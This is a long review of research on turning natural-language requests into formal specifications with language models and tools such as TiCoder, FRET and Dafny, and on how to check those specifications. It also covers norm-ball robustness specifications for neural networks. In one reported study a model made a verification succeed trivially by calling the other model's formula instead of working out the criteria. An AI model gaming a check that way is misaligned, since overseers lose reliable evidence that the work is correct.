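LTLGuard's best setup matched the expert's formula for 75% of a harder set of 36 requirements. But 15 of the 36 had the same structure as an example in the store, and when Andresel and colleagues removed the overlapping examples, accuracy fell to 50%, or 64% if they also accepted other plausible readings. For instance, the expert read the condition in "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually" as meaning that a and b are not both true. Without the matching example, the model translated it as meaning that both are false, which is at least as natural in English. The researchers could change which reading the model produced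 by changing the formula stored with the example.

The store is therefore partly a record of how one group of engineers uses ambiguous phrases. People can write down this narrow knowledge once and reuse it, but if nobody has recorded a phrase, somebody has to ask the user what it means.

*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes TiCoder, a system that asks users about tests to find out what they want a program to do. A language model writes several candidate programs and several tests. TiCoder runs every test on every program and picks the test that divides the programs most evenly into those that pass and those that fail. It then asks the user whether that test is right and discards the programs that are inconsistent with the answer. For instance, if the request is to find the elements that two lists share, TiCoder might ask whether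 [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user says no, TiCoder discards every program that keeps repeats.

Fakhoury and colleagues tried this with 15 programmers, six from industry and nine from universities. Each did three short Python tasks, using a different assistant for each one. In each task, they had to identify the one correct program among five suggestions. They succeeded 40% of the time when they were asked no questions beforehand. When they first judged two tests as right or wrong, they succeeded 84% of the time and reported less mental effort. When they had to supply the tests' outputs, they succeeded 64% of the time, which was not a statistically significant improvement on 40%.

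Users are the final authority on what they want, but they can still answer questions about it wrongly. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0. Every participant who saw the claim that 1, 2, 4, 6 should give 0 accepted it, but half of those who had to fill in the answer themselves wrote 3. Both groups had the same description of the task, so the mistake came from applying it. Given the answer 3, TiCoder would have discarded every correct program.

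A proof-only AI could do part of TiCoder's work. Given two candidate programs, it could search for an input on which they differ, without needing a language model to generate a useful test. But the candidates still have to match what a person might mean by "duplicates" or "shared elements", and TiCoder produces them with a model trained on a great deal of human writing and code.

### Supplying what the request leaves out

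Lahiri reports that postconditions written by language models caught one in eight real bugs in large Java projects. The figure comes from Endres and colleagues, who used Defects4J, a collection of past bugs with the faulty and repaired versions of each program. They gave GPT-4 and a smaller open model, StarChat, the comments describing each method and some of the surrounding code. Each model wrote ten postconditions per method under each of two prompts. They counted a bug as caught if at least one postcondition passed every test on the repaired program and failed a test on the faulty one.

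The two models together caught 64 of 525 bugs (12%) across both prompts. The best single pairing of model and prompt caught 47 (9%). The researchers used the repaired program to find out which postconditions were right. A developer who has only the faulty program would have to judge whether each alarm came from a bug or from a wrong postcondition.

In one case, a comment said that the program should produce "a new line with reversed direction", but the program lost precision when it computed the direction. GPT-4 wrote that the dot product of the old and new directions must equal minus the squared length of the old one. Endres and colleagues call this "algebraic world knowledge". A proof-only AI would have the algebra, but it would not know that the English words "reversed direction" mean the negation of a vector.

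Newer models do better. In *SpecProbe*, Zhang, Wang and Zhai (2025) ran a similar test on 726 Defects4J bugs. GPT-5.5 caught 233 of them, or 32%, and GPT-4o caught 88. A model with only 7 billion parameters that they had trained for the task caught 80, at less than a seven-hundredth of GPT-5.5's cost per postcondition. These bugs and their repairs have been public for years, so some may have been in the models' training data. On 29 bugs repaired after July 2025, GPT-5.5 caught four and the small model caught three, but these numbers are too small to compare the two models.

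The small model did best on bugs that showed in a method's return value. It caught none of the 39 bugs involving input and output streams, because the rules those methods broke were mostly unwritten. For example, one encoder added a line break when given empty input. Its users expected empty output, but nobody had written this in a comment. A programmer who has used other encoders might guess the rule, which suggests that broader experience of software would help.

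Guessing can produce false alarms, however. When Zhang and colleagues had the small model write one postcondition for each of 500 randomly chosen methods, 94 raised an alarm. The researchers examined all 94 alarms and found that 84 were false because the postcondition was wrong or too strict. Of the other ten, three exposed a clear conflict between the documentation and the code, and seven involved documentation too vague to determine whether the alarm was correct.

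In *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications*, Tagliaferro, Guindani and colleagues (2026) wrote out 71 requirements by hand from free-text descriptions of three scenarios in which robots work with people, such as delivering coffee. When Gemini 3.1 Pro extracted requirements from the same descriptions, it missed 28 of the 71. In one scenario it left out the robot's battery charge and the person's fatigue, and it often omitted conditions for detecting failures or making sure that a task finishes. It also added plausible constraints that the descriptions did not contain, such as a safe following distance.

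A safe following distance may well be a good idea, but if the specification requires one that nobody asked for, a robot that does everything its users want could fail verification. A broad model of the world generates many such suggestions, and somebody still has to accept or reject each one.

The model next decided which requirements the formal description of the scenario could express, and it got 63 of 71 right. To make this possible, the researchers had listed the description's limits in the prompt, including that it had no way to detect physical damage. Finally, the model translated the suitable requirements into 72 queries for UPPAAL, a model checker, which is a program that examines the possible runs of a system model. A typical query asks for the probability that a robot reaches a place within a given time. UPPAAL accepted 69 of the queries, and 56 of the 72 (78%) had the right meaning.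 Only 25 of those 56 matched the researchers' own queries word for word, and another language model judged the other 31 equivalent.

Tagliaferro and colleagues tested each stage with correct input, so mistakes at one stage could not affect the next. If errors were independent and occurred at the same rates in a full run, only about 44% of the verifiable requirements would become correct queries. Most of the loss would come from extraction, where the model has to pick out the relevant information from ordinary prose.

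### Choosing symbols and connecting them to things

An LTL formula is built from propositions, which are symbols that are true or false at each step. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) studied how well language models choose these propositions. They took 15 requirements from seven real specification documents, had six models translate each one five times, and graded the 450 formulas by hand. The share of correct first attempts ranged from 63% for GPT-5 mini to 83% for GPT-5.2.

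Badly formed propositions were among the most common faults. Some models combined several behaviours in one symbol. Others used separate symbols for "connection successful" and "connection unsuccessful", when one symbol and its negation would have been enough. A reader can tell that the two exclude each other, but a prover would allow runs in which both are true unless the specification ruled them out. Newcomb and Ochoa suggest that accuracy might improve if developers supplied the propositions in advance, though this would take extra work.

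The models had the most trouble with a requirement that allowed a manual override except under two conditions, named EMCON and HERO. Only 17% of their attempts at it were correct. One model wrote that if automatic control is active and neither condition holds, the override is permitted at the next step. This does not forbid the override when one of the conditions holds, so a system that always permits it would satisfy the formula. Newcomb and Ochoa note that the formula doesn't depend on what the acronyms mean. The mistake was in the logic, and a narrow AI system trained to handle the word "except" might have avoided it without knowing what either acronym means.

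Another requirement was that only the person who started a call may talk and everyone else may only listen. The models were right 27% of the time. They often covered only the speaker or only the listeners. This is also a failure to carry over the sentence's content, and correcting it takes no special knowledge of telephones.

Somebody does have to know what EMCON is when the formula is applied to a real system. The symbol needs a plain-words description of the condition it stands for, and then a signal in the machine that is on when that condition holds. None of these translation experiments tested that step. A formula can translate its sentence perfectly and still fail because the signal for one of its symbols comes on late.

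### Controlled languages

Requirements are easier to translate if people write them in a restricted language. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, FRET, accepts sentences in a restricted form of English called FRETISH. A sentence has slots for when the requirement applies, what triggers it, which component must act, with what probability, how soon, and what the component must achieve, called the response. Only the component, the word "shall" and the response are required. FRET translates a completed sentence into temporal logic by fixed rules that require no knowledge of the subject matter.

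Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, used it for a robot that helps people get dressed. One requirement was that the robot should stop as soon as it loses track of the user. In FRETISH, this became "Upon loss_of_user_tracking Robot shall immediately satisfy motion_stopped". Writing l for loss of tracking and m for motion stopped, FRET generated:

G((¬l ∧ X l) → X m) ∧ (l → m)

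The left part covers every moment when tracking goes from present to lost, and the right part covers a run that begins with tracking already lost. In both cases the robot must be stationary at that moment, but it need not stay stationary. A robot that stops for one step and then moves again while still unable to track the user satisfies the specification.

If asked whether the robot can move while tracking is lost, a proof-only AI would produce this run as a counterexample. Someone who knows why the robot must stop would recognise the run as dangerous. Replacing "upon" with "whenever" fixes the requirement, because FRET then requires m at every step where l is true. The controlled language made the meaning exact, but the writer still had to know how the two words differ and which one the situation called for.

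Chakraborty and colleagues turned 146 requirements into 117 different FRETISH sentences, since some requirements turned out to be the same and others had to be split. They had to replace vague words with numbers. "Timely" became five steps of the system's clock in one requirement and 30 seconds in another, and a "high level of accuracy" in detecting collisions became a probability of at least 0.9. No translation rule could have produced these numbers, which came from a colleague's experience of running dressing experiments in the laboratory.

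The work took ten weeks, including about ten hours of discussion with that expert to clarify ambiguous or incomplete requirements. The discussion averaged about four minutes per requirement, not counting the time the expert spent reviewing all the requirements beforehand and checking every finished sentence. This is modest, but an earlier project had already contributed much of the knowledge about people, arms and sleeves when it identified the hazards of dressing someone with a robot and derived the requirements from them.

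FRET can also check whether any system could satisfy all the requirements at once. It found that a rule requiring immediate confirmation of a command when there was a risk conflicted with another requiring several kinds of input before confirmation. It also revealed that the requirements didn't fully specify the robot's initial state. The underlying solver ran out of time on some groups of requirements, and one run crashed. A proof-only AI could probably do these checks better, but the researchers would still have to decide which of two conflicting rules to change.

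Engineers can combine controlled languages with language models. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) reports, without giving figures, that in one project translating ambiguous requirements into FRETISH and then into logic was significantly more accurate than translating them directly into logic. An engineer can also read and correct the FRETISH version much more easily than the formula above.

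### How much the translator has to know

The argument for a general model, or a person, is that any unstated fact about the user or the surroundings might matter to a request, as with Smith's refrigerator, and nobody can list all such facts in advance. Lahiri writes that human developers resolve ambiguity through domain knowledge and conversation, whereas a language model relies on patterns in its training data that are not specific to the user. On this view, even a very knowledgeable model sometimes has to ask. The argument is convincing for requests that concern a whole system and for systems that have no coherent specification.

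In a narrow domain, however, the same unstated facts recur, so people can write them down once. LTLGuard's examples, the robot study's list of modelling limits and 3DGen all take this approach. 3DGen, which Lahiri describes, uses language models to translate published network standards into a language made only for describing data formats, and has produced verified parsers for 20 standard formats. Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan report in their survey of the field, *Leveraging LLMs for Formal Software Requirements*, that an earlier tool, Req2Spec, formalised 71% of a set of automotive requirements from Bosch. They conclude that language models do best on small tasks with well-defined meanings, and that specifying larger parts of a program takes a deeper understanding of how it behaves.

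The small models in these studies are weaker evidence than their size suggests that a translator needs only narrow knowledge. Zhang and colleagues trained a general-purpose coding model on about 1,500 examples, with reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger general model. After this training, the model's first postcondition was consistent with the repaired program's tests 43% of the time. Training it on examples without the reasoning gave 14%, barely above the 12.5% it reached before any additional training. LTLGuard also uses general language models. These results show that a translator can be small and inexpensive, but they don't show that it can work without knowledge of the world. FRET's converter has no such knowledge, but it depends on people to write the sentences it converts.

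None of the experiments can show how much context real projects need, because nearly all of them compared the output with an answer that somebody already had. For Defects4J it was the repaired program, for the LTL studies an expert's formula or judgement, and for the robots a list that the researchers had written. In a larger test of TiCoder, on two sets of Python problems, even the user's answers were taken from the correct program, so they were always right. Accuracy rose by an average of about 46 percentage points within five questions, but a real user may not have decided what the program should do, or may answer wrongly, as half the participants did with the missing number. Beg and colleagues list the lack of standard annotated datasets as an obstacle to progress. Better datasets would make the comparisons fairer, but their reference answers would still omit any fact that nobody thought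 to record.

In a more informative experiment, a general model and a narrow tool would each write a specification for a system before anyone used it. After users had reported faults, the experimenters would count how many of those faults each specification would have ruled out.

Whether writing the formulas takes a general language model would matter for Kumar and Garrabrant's concern about systems that know people well enough to manipulate them. If it does, the arrangement as a whole includes a system that knows a great deal about people, and users have to rely on that system's account of what they want. Users who work with FRET and an expert don't have to rely on such a system, but they need the expert's time.

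## Checking that a specification says what was meant

Somebody has to check that a specification matches what the user wanted, whether an engineer wrote it with FRET or a language model produced it. No program can do this check alone, because it would need a record of the user's intentions to compare the specification with, and a record precise enough for that would be another specification that somebody would have to check.

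### Too loose and too strict

*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses sets to describe the problem. Let S be the set of input–output pairs that a specification allows, and I the set of pairs that the user would accept. The specification is right if S = I. It is too loose if S contains a pair that is not in I, and too strict if I contains a pair that is not in S. It can be both at once. A prover can work with S but cannot check it against I, which only the user knows.

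In one example, the user wants the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is no such position. Counting from 0, the answer for 6, 0, 1, 2, 3 is 1. A formula that also allows −1 for this list is too loose. A formula that always requires such a position is too strict, because it allows no answer for 1, 2, 3. A prover could find the second fault without information about what the user wanted, since no program can meet a specification that leaves an input without an answer. It could not find the first fault this way, because many programs can meet the loose formula.

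Researchers use "sound" and "complete" for these properties, but in opposite senses. Lahiri calls a specification sound if it rejects no correct behaviour, whereas Dai and colleagues call it sound if it allows no incorrect behaviour.

| Property | Dai and colleagues | Lahiri |
|---|---|---|
| Not too loose (S ⊆ I) | sound | complete |
| Not too strict (I ⊆ S) | complete | sound |

### The common-elements specification

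A specification can be too loose even after experts have approved it. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, examined one that GPT-4 had written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover. The task was to find the elements that two arrays, a and b, have in common. The specification had two conditions:

- for every x, if x is in the result, then x is in a and x is in b
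- no number occurs twice in the result

The dataset's compilers reviewed this specification by hand and labelled it strong, their highest rating. But the empty list satisfies both conditions whatever the arrays contain, because it has no elements that could violate them. The first condition excludes wrong numbers from the result but doesn't require the right ones to be included. Changing "if" to "if and only if" fixes it.

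Lahiri found the fault by changing the expected outputs of tests. One test had the arrays [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], with the expected result [4, 5]. The method first uses Dafny's prover to check whether the specification accepts this result. It then alters the result, for instance by dropping a number or inserting a random one, and checks again. The score is the share of altered results that the specification rejects. This specification rejected [6], which is not in the second array, but accepted [4] and [5], and scored 0.6.

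Lahiri applied the method to 64 specifications. Those that the reviewers had labelled strong scored above 0.66 and those labelled weak scored below it, with a few exceptions. The exceptions included at least two more mislabelled specifications. One was meant to specify the largest difference between any two numbers in a list, but it required only that the result be no smaller than any difference, so an answer of one million would usually satisfy it. The method also exposed mistakes in the tests, such as one that gave the cube of 5 as 25.

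The prover does the checking here, but people supply the expected outputs. The method also assumes that every altered output is wrong. If it had changed 4, 5 to 5, 4, the repaired specification would have accepted the new order and received a lower score for it, although Lahiri considers that order acceptable too.

### Checks that need only a prover

Some faults are visible in the formulas themselves. A specification is vacuous if no input satisfies its precondition, because every program then meets it. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by having the prover try to derive a contradiction from the specification's assumptions. If the prover finds one, nothing can satisfy the assumptions, but if it doesn't, the specification may still be vacuous, because provers can miss contradictions, though a stronger prover would miss fewer.

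Vacuity has caused trouble in practice. *IronSpec*, by Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, reports that in January 2022 the company Notional Finance found a bug that allowed double spending in a verified contract it was running on a blockchain. Part of the specification was vacuous, so the proof had succeeded despite the bug, and manual inspection had missed it.

Goldweber and colleagues built tools to detect such faults and used them to find ten specification bugs in six verified systems. Their simplest tool looks for outputs that no postcondition mentions and inputs that no postcondition depends on. In an Amazon Web Services encryption library, it led them to a specification that constrained only part of the output. They confirmed that an encryption routine could return a single zero byte for every message and still pass verification. The library's actual code appeared to be correct.

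Another tool from Goldweber and colleagues makes small changes to the specification and keeps any stricter version that the existing program still provably meets. If it finds one, the original specification allows some behaviour that the program never shows. The developer looks at an example of that behaviour and decides whether to forbid it. Sometimes the extra freedom is deliberate, as in seL4's specification, which lets the scheduler pick any ready thread. A proof-only AI could produce the examples, but Goldweber and colleagues write that "human intuition is always the final oracle".

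Trying to prove that a program meets its specification also checks the specification. Proof attempts forced hundreds of changes to the seL4 specification, and would have exposed the wrong constant in the libcrux specification if anyone had run the proof.

### Comparing a specification with a program

A successful proof shows that the specification allows what the program does, but not how much else it allows. Zeng, Che and colleagues (2026), in *VeriEquivBench*, therefore test the reverse direction as well. Write M(x) for the program's output on input x, and Q(x, y) for the statement that the postcondition accepts y as an output for x. For every input that satisfies the precondition, the prover must establish:

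1. Q(x, M(x))
2. for every y, if Q(x, y) then y = M(x)

The first line is ordinary verification. The second means that the specification accepts only the program's output. Zeng and colleagues use the term "equivalence score" for a positive result on both lines. Their example is a program that returns the larger of two numbers, a and b, with the postcondition that the result is at least a. For a = 1 and b = 5, the program returns 5, but the postcondition also accepts 1, so the second line is false.

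They ran the test on three older collections of Dafny programs whose specifications other researchers had used as reference answers or training material. The shares that passed were 76%, 61% and 43%, though the people who assembled the last collection had not aimed for complete specifications. These figures may be too low, because the prover can fail on a specification that determines the output. Silva and colleagues give the example of a program that squares every number in an array. Its specification allows only one result but fails the test because of a technicality about when the program allocates memory.

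Silva and colleagues count a specification as weak only when they find a second program that provably meets it and an input on which that program's output differs from the original program's. In one case, the task was to find how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too high. The postcondition required only that the answer not be negative. A program that always returns 0 meets it, but for a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462.

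Silva and colleagues classified all 3,910 programs in their dataset this way, 91% automatically, and found that 3,323 had weak specifications. Some of the programs came from VeriEquivBench, for which a language model had written two specifications of each problem, one meant to be strong and one meant to be weak. Among files containing a single routine, 70% of the specifications labelled strong were weak. Human reviewers did much better on a smaller collection that they labelled by hand. Silva and colleagues disagreed with 20 of its 218 labels, in 19 cases because the reviewers had labelled a weak specification strong.

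The same method works on larger systems. Silva and colleagues recount how Fonseca's team found that the specification of IronFleet, a verified distributed system, did not require each request to take effect exactly once. The team disabled the code that discards repeated requests, and the system still passed verification.

A specification that is weak in this sense may still be strict enough. The repaired common-elements specification allows 4 and 5 in either order, so Silva and colleagues' method would classify it as weak, although a user may not care about the order. A specification that allows only one output can also be wrong, because a program and its specification can match each other without matching the request. Zeng and colleagues saw this happen when they asked three models from 2025 to write programs together with their specifications. GPT-5 did best, producing matching pairs for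 2.65% of a set of new problems, but many of these pairs solved a simpler problem than the one given.

### Formalizing a request twice

Another approach is to formalize the same request several times and see whether the results agree. The simplest version is to generate many specifications with a language model, use a prover to group those that are logically equivalent, and accept the largest group. This fails when the model tends to repeat the same mistake. For the task about the last drop in a list, Dai and colleagues generated 30 specifications with one model. Eight wrongly allowed −1 for every list and only five were correct, so the method accepted an incorrect specification.

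Their remedy is to make the model express the request in two different formal languages, which they build specially for each task:

1. The model writes ten specifications in ordinary logic.
2. A program cuts these into fragments and turns the fragments into the vocabulary of two new languages. For a formula such as "if p then q", one language might have a single construct for "if p then" and another for q, while the other language has separate constructs for p, for q and for "if … then".
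3. The program chooses the cuts so that both languages can express all ten specifications, but the formulas never have the same structure in both.
4. The model writes ten new specifications in each language.
5. A solver compares them, and the method accepts a specification only if the solver proves it equivalent to one written in the other language.

Dai and colleagues call such pairs contrapuntal, after the musical term for independent melodies that fit together. They counted a specification as correct if it accepted the reference outputs and rejected every buggy program in a test set. In tests with GPT-5.4 mini on programming-contest problems, 50% of the specifications their method accepted were correct, compared with 26% for voting and 9% for unfiltered output.

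The method achieves this by accepting far fewer specifications. Averaged over three model settings, it accepted a specification for only 9% of the contest problems, while voting accepted one for 49%. But the models' first attempts included a correct specification for only 13% of the problems, so many of the specifications that voting accepted must have been wrong. In about 18% of the method's failures, the solver could not determine whether some pair of specifications was equivalent, and a proof-only AI could reduce that number.

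Using a second language reduces shared mistakes but doesn't eliminate them. When two specifications of a contest problem were both wrong, they were wrong in the same way 10% of the time if both were written in ordinary logic, and 6% of the time if they were written in different languages. On an easier set of problems, the rate fell only from 25% to 22%. In most cases where the method accepted a wrong specification, none of the ten original attempts had been right, so the model had based its specifications in both languages on its own misreading of the problem.

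A program can agree with its specification because both contain the same mistake. In *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, Maji (2026) had one model turn the numerical entry criteria of clinical trials into a formula and another write a program to apply them. Dafny then checked the program against the formula. When both models worked from the same list of criteria, which Maji had extracted beforehand, the proof succeeded at the first attempt for 50 of 52 documents. If that list had contained a wrong age limit, both models would have used it and the proof would still have succeeded.

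When each model read the original text for itself, agreement was much lower. With GPT-4.1-mini in both roles, the proof succeeded for 54 of 91 documents, or 59%. The most capable pair that Maji tested agreed on only 34% of documents. Some of the disagreement came from the instructions, since Maji told one model to follow the wording literally and the other to infer limits that the text only implied. There were no reference answers, so nobody knows how many of the agreed versions were right. In one case, the proof succeeded trivially because the second model, instead of working out the criteria, wrote a program that called the first model's formula.

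Suppose a trial accepts patients "between 18 and 65", and two models both write formulas that exclude people who are exactly 65. A prover will correctly find the formulas equivalent, as it would if both included those people. Only the trial's organisers, or a record of whom they admitted, can show which reading is right.

Disagreement between versions is more informative than agreement, because it means at least one version is wrong or the request is ambiguous. Dai and colleagues found an example in the task of checking whether a word, or any rotation of its letters, appears inside another word. The task description doesn't cover an empty word. In one of the two languages, eight of the model's ten specifications required the answer "no" for an empty word, and in the other all ten required "yes". Given one specification of each kind, a proof-only AI could return the empty word as an input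 on which they differ, and somebody could then ask the user which answer was intended.

### Examples and back-translation

People find it easier to judge an example or an English sentence than a formula, so TiCoder shows its users examples. In back-translation, a language model describes the formula in plain language, and a person or another model compares the description with the original request.

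Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, built a tool called Monty that combines the two. One of its tasks was to formalize the statement that an element inserted into a Java list at a valid index can be found at that index afterwards. A language model writes several candidate formulas, and Monty has it describe each one in English. A model then compares each description with the original statement clause by clause, in both directions, and gives a score from 0 to 1.

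One candidate's description began with the condition that the index is less than the size of the list. But inserting at the end of a list is also valid, and there the index equals the size. The comparison detected the missing case, and the candidate scored 0.525, below the threshold of 0.6. Two other candidates both scored 1, but when the inserted element was null, Java's value for "no object", one handled it and the other caused an error. The English descriptions had not shown this difference, so Monty looked for a concrete case where the two behaved differently and asked which behaviour was intended.

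On one dataset, 91.6% of Monty's answers were correct with a 32-billion-parameter model, compared with 75% for the same model alone. On another dataset, the figures were 85% with Monty and 64% without it. A program that knew the right formula answered the questions in place of a user, so the figures don't measure how well Monty works with users who are mistaken or undecided.

Comparing the specification with the original request is essential. Dai and colleagues also tested a method without this comparison, which translates a formula into English and back into logic, and accepts the original formula if the two are equivalent. On the contest problems, with GPT-5.4 mini, only 11% of the specifications the method accepted were correct, barely more than the 9% with no filter. An accurate English description of a wrong formula will usually translate back into the same wrong formula.

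### Comparison with a running system

If a system already exists, engineers can check its specification through trace validation. As *Specula* (2026) describes it, they add code to the system to record its runs, and a program checks whether the specification allows each recorded run. *SysMoBench* (2025) uses this method to grade AI-written specifications of eleven real systems, including the databases Redis and Etcd. The method can detect a specification that is too strict to describe the system, but not one that is too loose, because a specification that allows everything also allows every recorded run.

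*Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (Dubray, 2026) applies a more demanding version to the payment software of Dubray's own restaurant. The software has to keep the till, the card terminal and the payment company's records in agreement. Dubray recorded 101 steps from 23 scenarios, such as a declined card or a customer tapping just as a member of staff cancels. Each recording contains the state before the step, the action, and the state after. A program grades a specification by putting it in the first state, applying the action, and checking that the result exactly matches the recorded second state. As a control, Dubray removed one rule from a correct specification, and the altered specification failed exactly the three steps that depended on that rule.

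Claude models then wrote specifications from about 3,000 lines of the software's source code. In the simplest of three formats, average scores ranged from 95.8% for Haiku 4.5 to 100% for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. In another format, Haiku scored zero. Most of the rules it wrote were right, but it had connected the parts wrongly, so none of the specifications ran.

A specification with a perfect score includes the software's bugs, as does any specification taken from code. In two of the recorded scenarios, the software charged $16.80 for a $21.80 order and marked the order as paid. A specification had to reproduce this to score 100%. After Dubray tested a patch for the bugs and made new recordings, the old reference specification failed on six of the 99 steps, the ones whose behaviour the patch had changed.

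To find bugs, Dubray had to state what the software should do. He derived properties such as "no lost charge" from its comments and code, and a model checker searched a hand-written model for violations. It found, for example, that if staff cancelled a payment while the terminal was setting it up, the customer could still tap and be charged without the till recording the payment. A proof-only AI could have done this search if given the model and the properties.

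All the recordings came from runs against an emulator, a program in the same code repository that imitates the payment company's service. When the till repeats a payment request, the service is supposed to refuse it and identify the existing payment. Both the till's software and the emulator used a field for the identifier that the real service doesn't send, so the till's recovery code could never have worked. The recordings could not reveal the mistake because the emulator contained the same mistake. Dubray discovered it by sending a repeated request to the payment company's own test service.

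Dubray also had to supply a requirement himself. Claude agents had written an early version of the patch that automatically refunded partial payments. He rejected it because the till doesn't control which employees may issue refunds, so the change would have let any employee issue them. The agents had the complete source code and a model checker, but neither contained his rule about who may issue refunds.

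## Norm-ball robustness as a specification for neural networks

For many neural networks, nobody can write down the rule the network should follow, whereas Dubray could put his refund rule into a sentence as soon as he saw that it was missing. A neural network is a function with thousands or millions of numerical parameters, which a training program adjusts until the outputs fit a collection of examples. A network that recognises road signs takes a grid of pixel values, computes a score for each label, and outputs the label with the highest score.

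The obvious specification, that the network answers "stop sign" exactly when the image shows one, requires a formula about pixel values that defines what counts as showing a stop sign at every angle and distance and under every shadow and layer of dirt. Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, consider writing such a formula very hard, if not impossible, for tasks that imitate human perception. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, think it would be no easier than directly programming a solution to the recognition problem.

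### The property

Researchers who verify networks usually prove something weaker. They take an image x that a person has given the label i, and choose a small number ε. Writing F(x)[i] for the network's score for label i, they ask a verifier to prove that for every image x′ and every other label j:

if ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, then F(x′)[i] > F(x′)[j]

The distance ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change in any pixel. The network must give x′ the same label as x if no pixel differs by more than ε. The images within distance ε of x form a norm ball. Other versions measure distance by the number of changed pixels, or by the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

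The property addresses a real fault. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes the discovery that a change too small for people to see can make an accurate network switch to a wrong label. An adversarial example is an input designed to cause a mistake.

The property is also very easy to write. The formula doesn't mention signs or digits, and the only knowledge of the world it needs is the label and the choice of ε. A program can use existing large collections of labelled images to produce ten thousand of these specifications in moments. A proof-only AI could work on them without being told that the numbers represent pictures.

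Each proof concerns one image, and extending the property to all images would make it useless. Suppose any two images differing by at most 0.1 in each pixel had to receive the same label. With pixel values from 0 to 1, we can turn any image into any other in ten such steps. No step could change the label, so the network would have to give every image the same label.

### A shifted stroke and a grey image

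MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has images of 28 by 28 pixels. If pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and ε = 0.1, the ball around an image contains every image in which each of the 784 pixels differs by at most 0.1. Shifting the digit one pixel to the right changes some pixels at the edges of its strokes from 0 to nearly 1, and others from nearly 1 to 0. The distance from the original is then nearly 1, about ten times ε, so the proof doesn't cover the shifted digit. The specification is too loose in this respect, because a network could have a proof for every image in the collection and still misread the shifted copies.

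Increasing ε doesn't help, because the ball would include the shifted digit only if ε were nearly 1. At ε = 0.5, every ball contains the grey image whose pixels are all 0.5, since pixel values range from 0 to 1. A 3 and a 7 then can't both have proofs, because the network would have to label the grey image as both. More generally, if two images with different labels are a distance d apart, the image halfway between them lies in both balls when ε is at least d/2.

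A proof-only AI could find this contradiction and calculate the largest ε that avoids it for a given set of labelled images. But it could not tell whether that ε was sensible, because two images in the same ball may look like different digits to a person.

### Changes of meaning inside the ball

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for such images. For a given digit, their program found the closest image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the original within the limit set by ε. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand. They showed the altered images to 40 people and counted a digit as changed if at least 70% of the people who judged it agreed on a new label.

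At ε = 0.4, the program changed the digit in 37 of 100 images, and the researcher working by hand changed it in 88%. Even at ε = 0.3, the program changed it in 21 of the 100.

They used these images to test a network that other researchers had proved robust at ε = 0.4 for at least 87% of the MNIST test images. On the program's 100 images, the network's answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, they matched people's labels 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but the specification was too strict because it required the network to keep answering "3" after the image had become a 5.

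People who verify networks for colour photographs use much smaller values, often written as fractions of 255 because each colour value is a whole number from 0 to 255. Participants in an experiment in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) compared photographs with altered versions. They judged 7% of the pairs to be different when the limit was 2/255, 11% at 4/255 and 39% at 8/255. These limits may still be acceptable, because a person can notice a difference and still see the same object. But Tramèr and colleagues cite an example in which a change of 16/255 made a cat look like the print on a shower curtain.

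Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a better distance, one aligned with human judgement, is as hard as solving the recognition task perfectly. They call a distance aligned if every image is closer to all images with the same label than to any image with a different one. Given such a distance and one labelled example of each digit, a program could label any new image correctly by finding the nearest example. So anyone who could write an aligned distance as a formula could also write the formula for "this image shows a 3", which the norm ball was meant to make unnecessary.

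### Attacks and ordinary images outside the ball

Gilmer and colleagues examined whether real attackers would stay inside the ball. They found well over fifty papers on defences that assumed an attacker who receives a random image and may change it only slightly. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because the viewers don't mind. A spammer can compose an image from scratch. To make a self-driving car miss a stop sign, an attacker can cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, which defeats even a network with a perfect robustness proof. At the time, Gilmer and colleagues could not find a compelling example of an attack in which the altered input had to be indistinguishable from the original.

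Ordinary images also fall outside the balls. Geng and colleagues report that verified balls around the MNIST training images covered 0% of the test images. In one example, a training image of a 1 had an adversarial example at a distance of 0.2, so no ball of that radius or larger could be verified around it. The test image they were trying to cover was much further away. Researchers can put a new ball around each test image, because the test images have labels too. But the images a network receives in use are unlabelled, so a proof about one of them can show that the network's answer is stable, but not that it is right.

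### The case for the property

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, accept that the norm ball is a highly limited description of real threats, but defend it because it is precise enough to let critics disprove claims of robustness. If developers claim that a defence is robust at ε = 0.1, a critic can refute the claim for a given image by finding a misclassified version within that distance. Research groups that use the same images and ε can also compare their results directly, which would be hard if each had its own idea of a realistic attack.

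They also argue that a network that fails this test will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions. On this view, robustness is necessary for reliability but not sufficient. Given Tramèr and colleagues' results, the argument applies only when ε is too small to change what the image shows. At ε = 0.4, a network that reads digits as people do ought to fail the test for many images.

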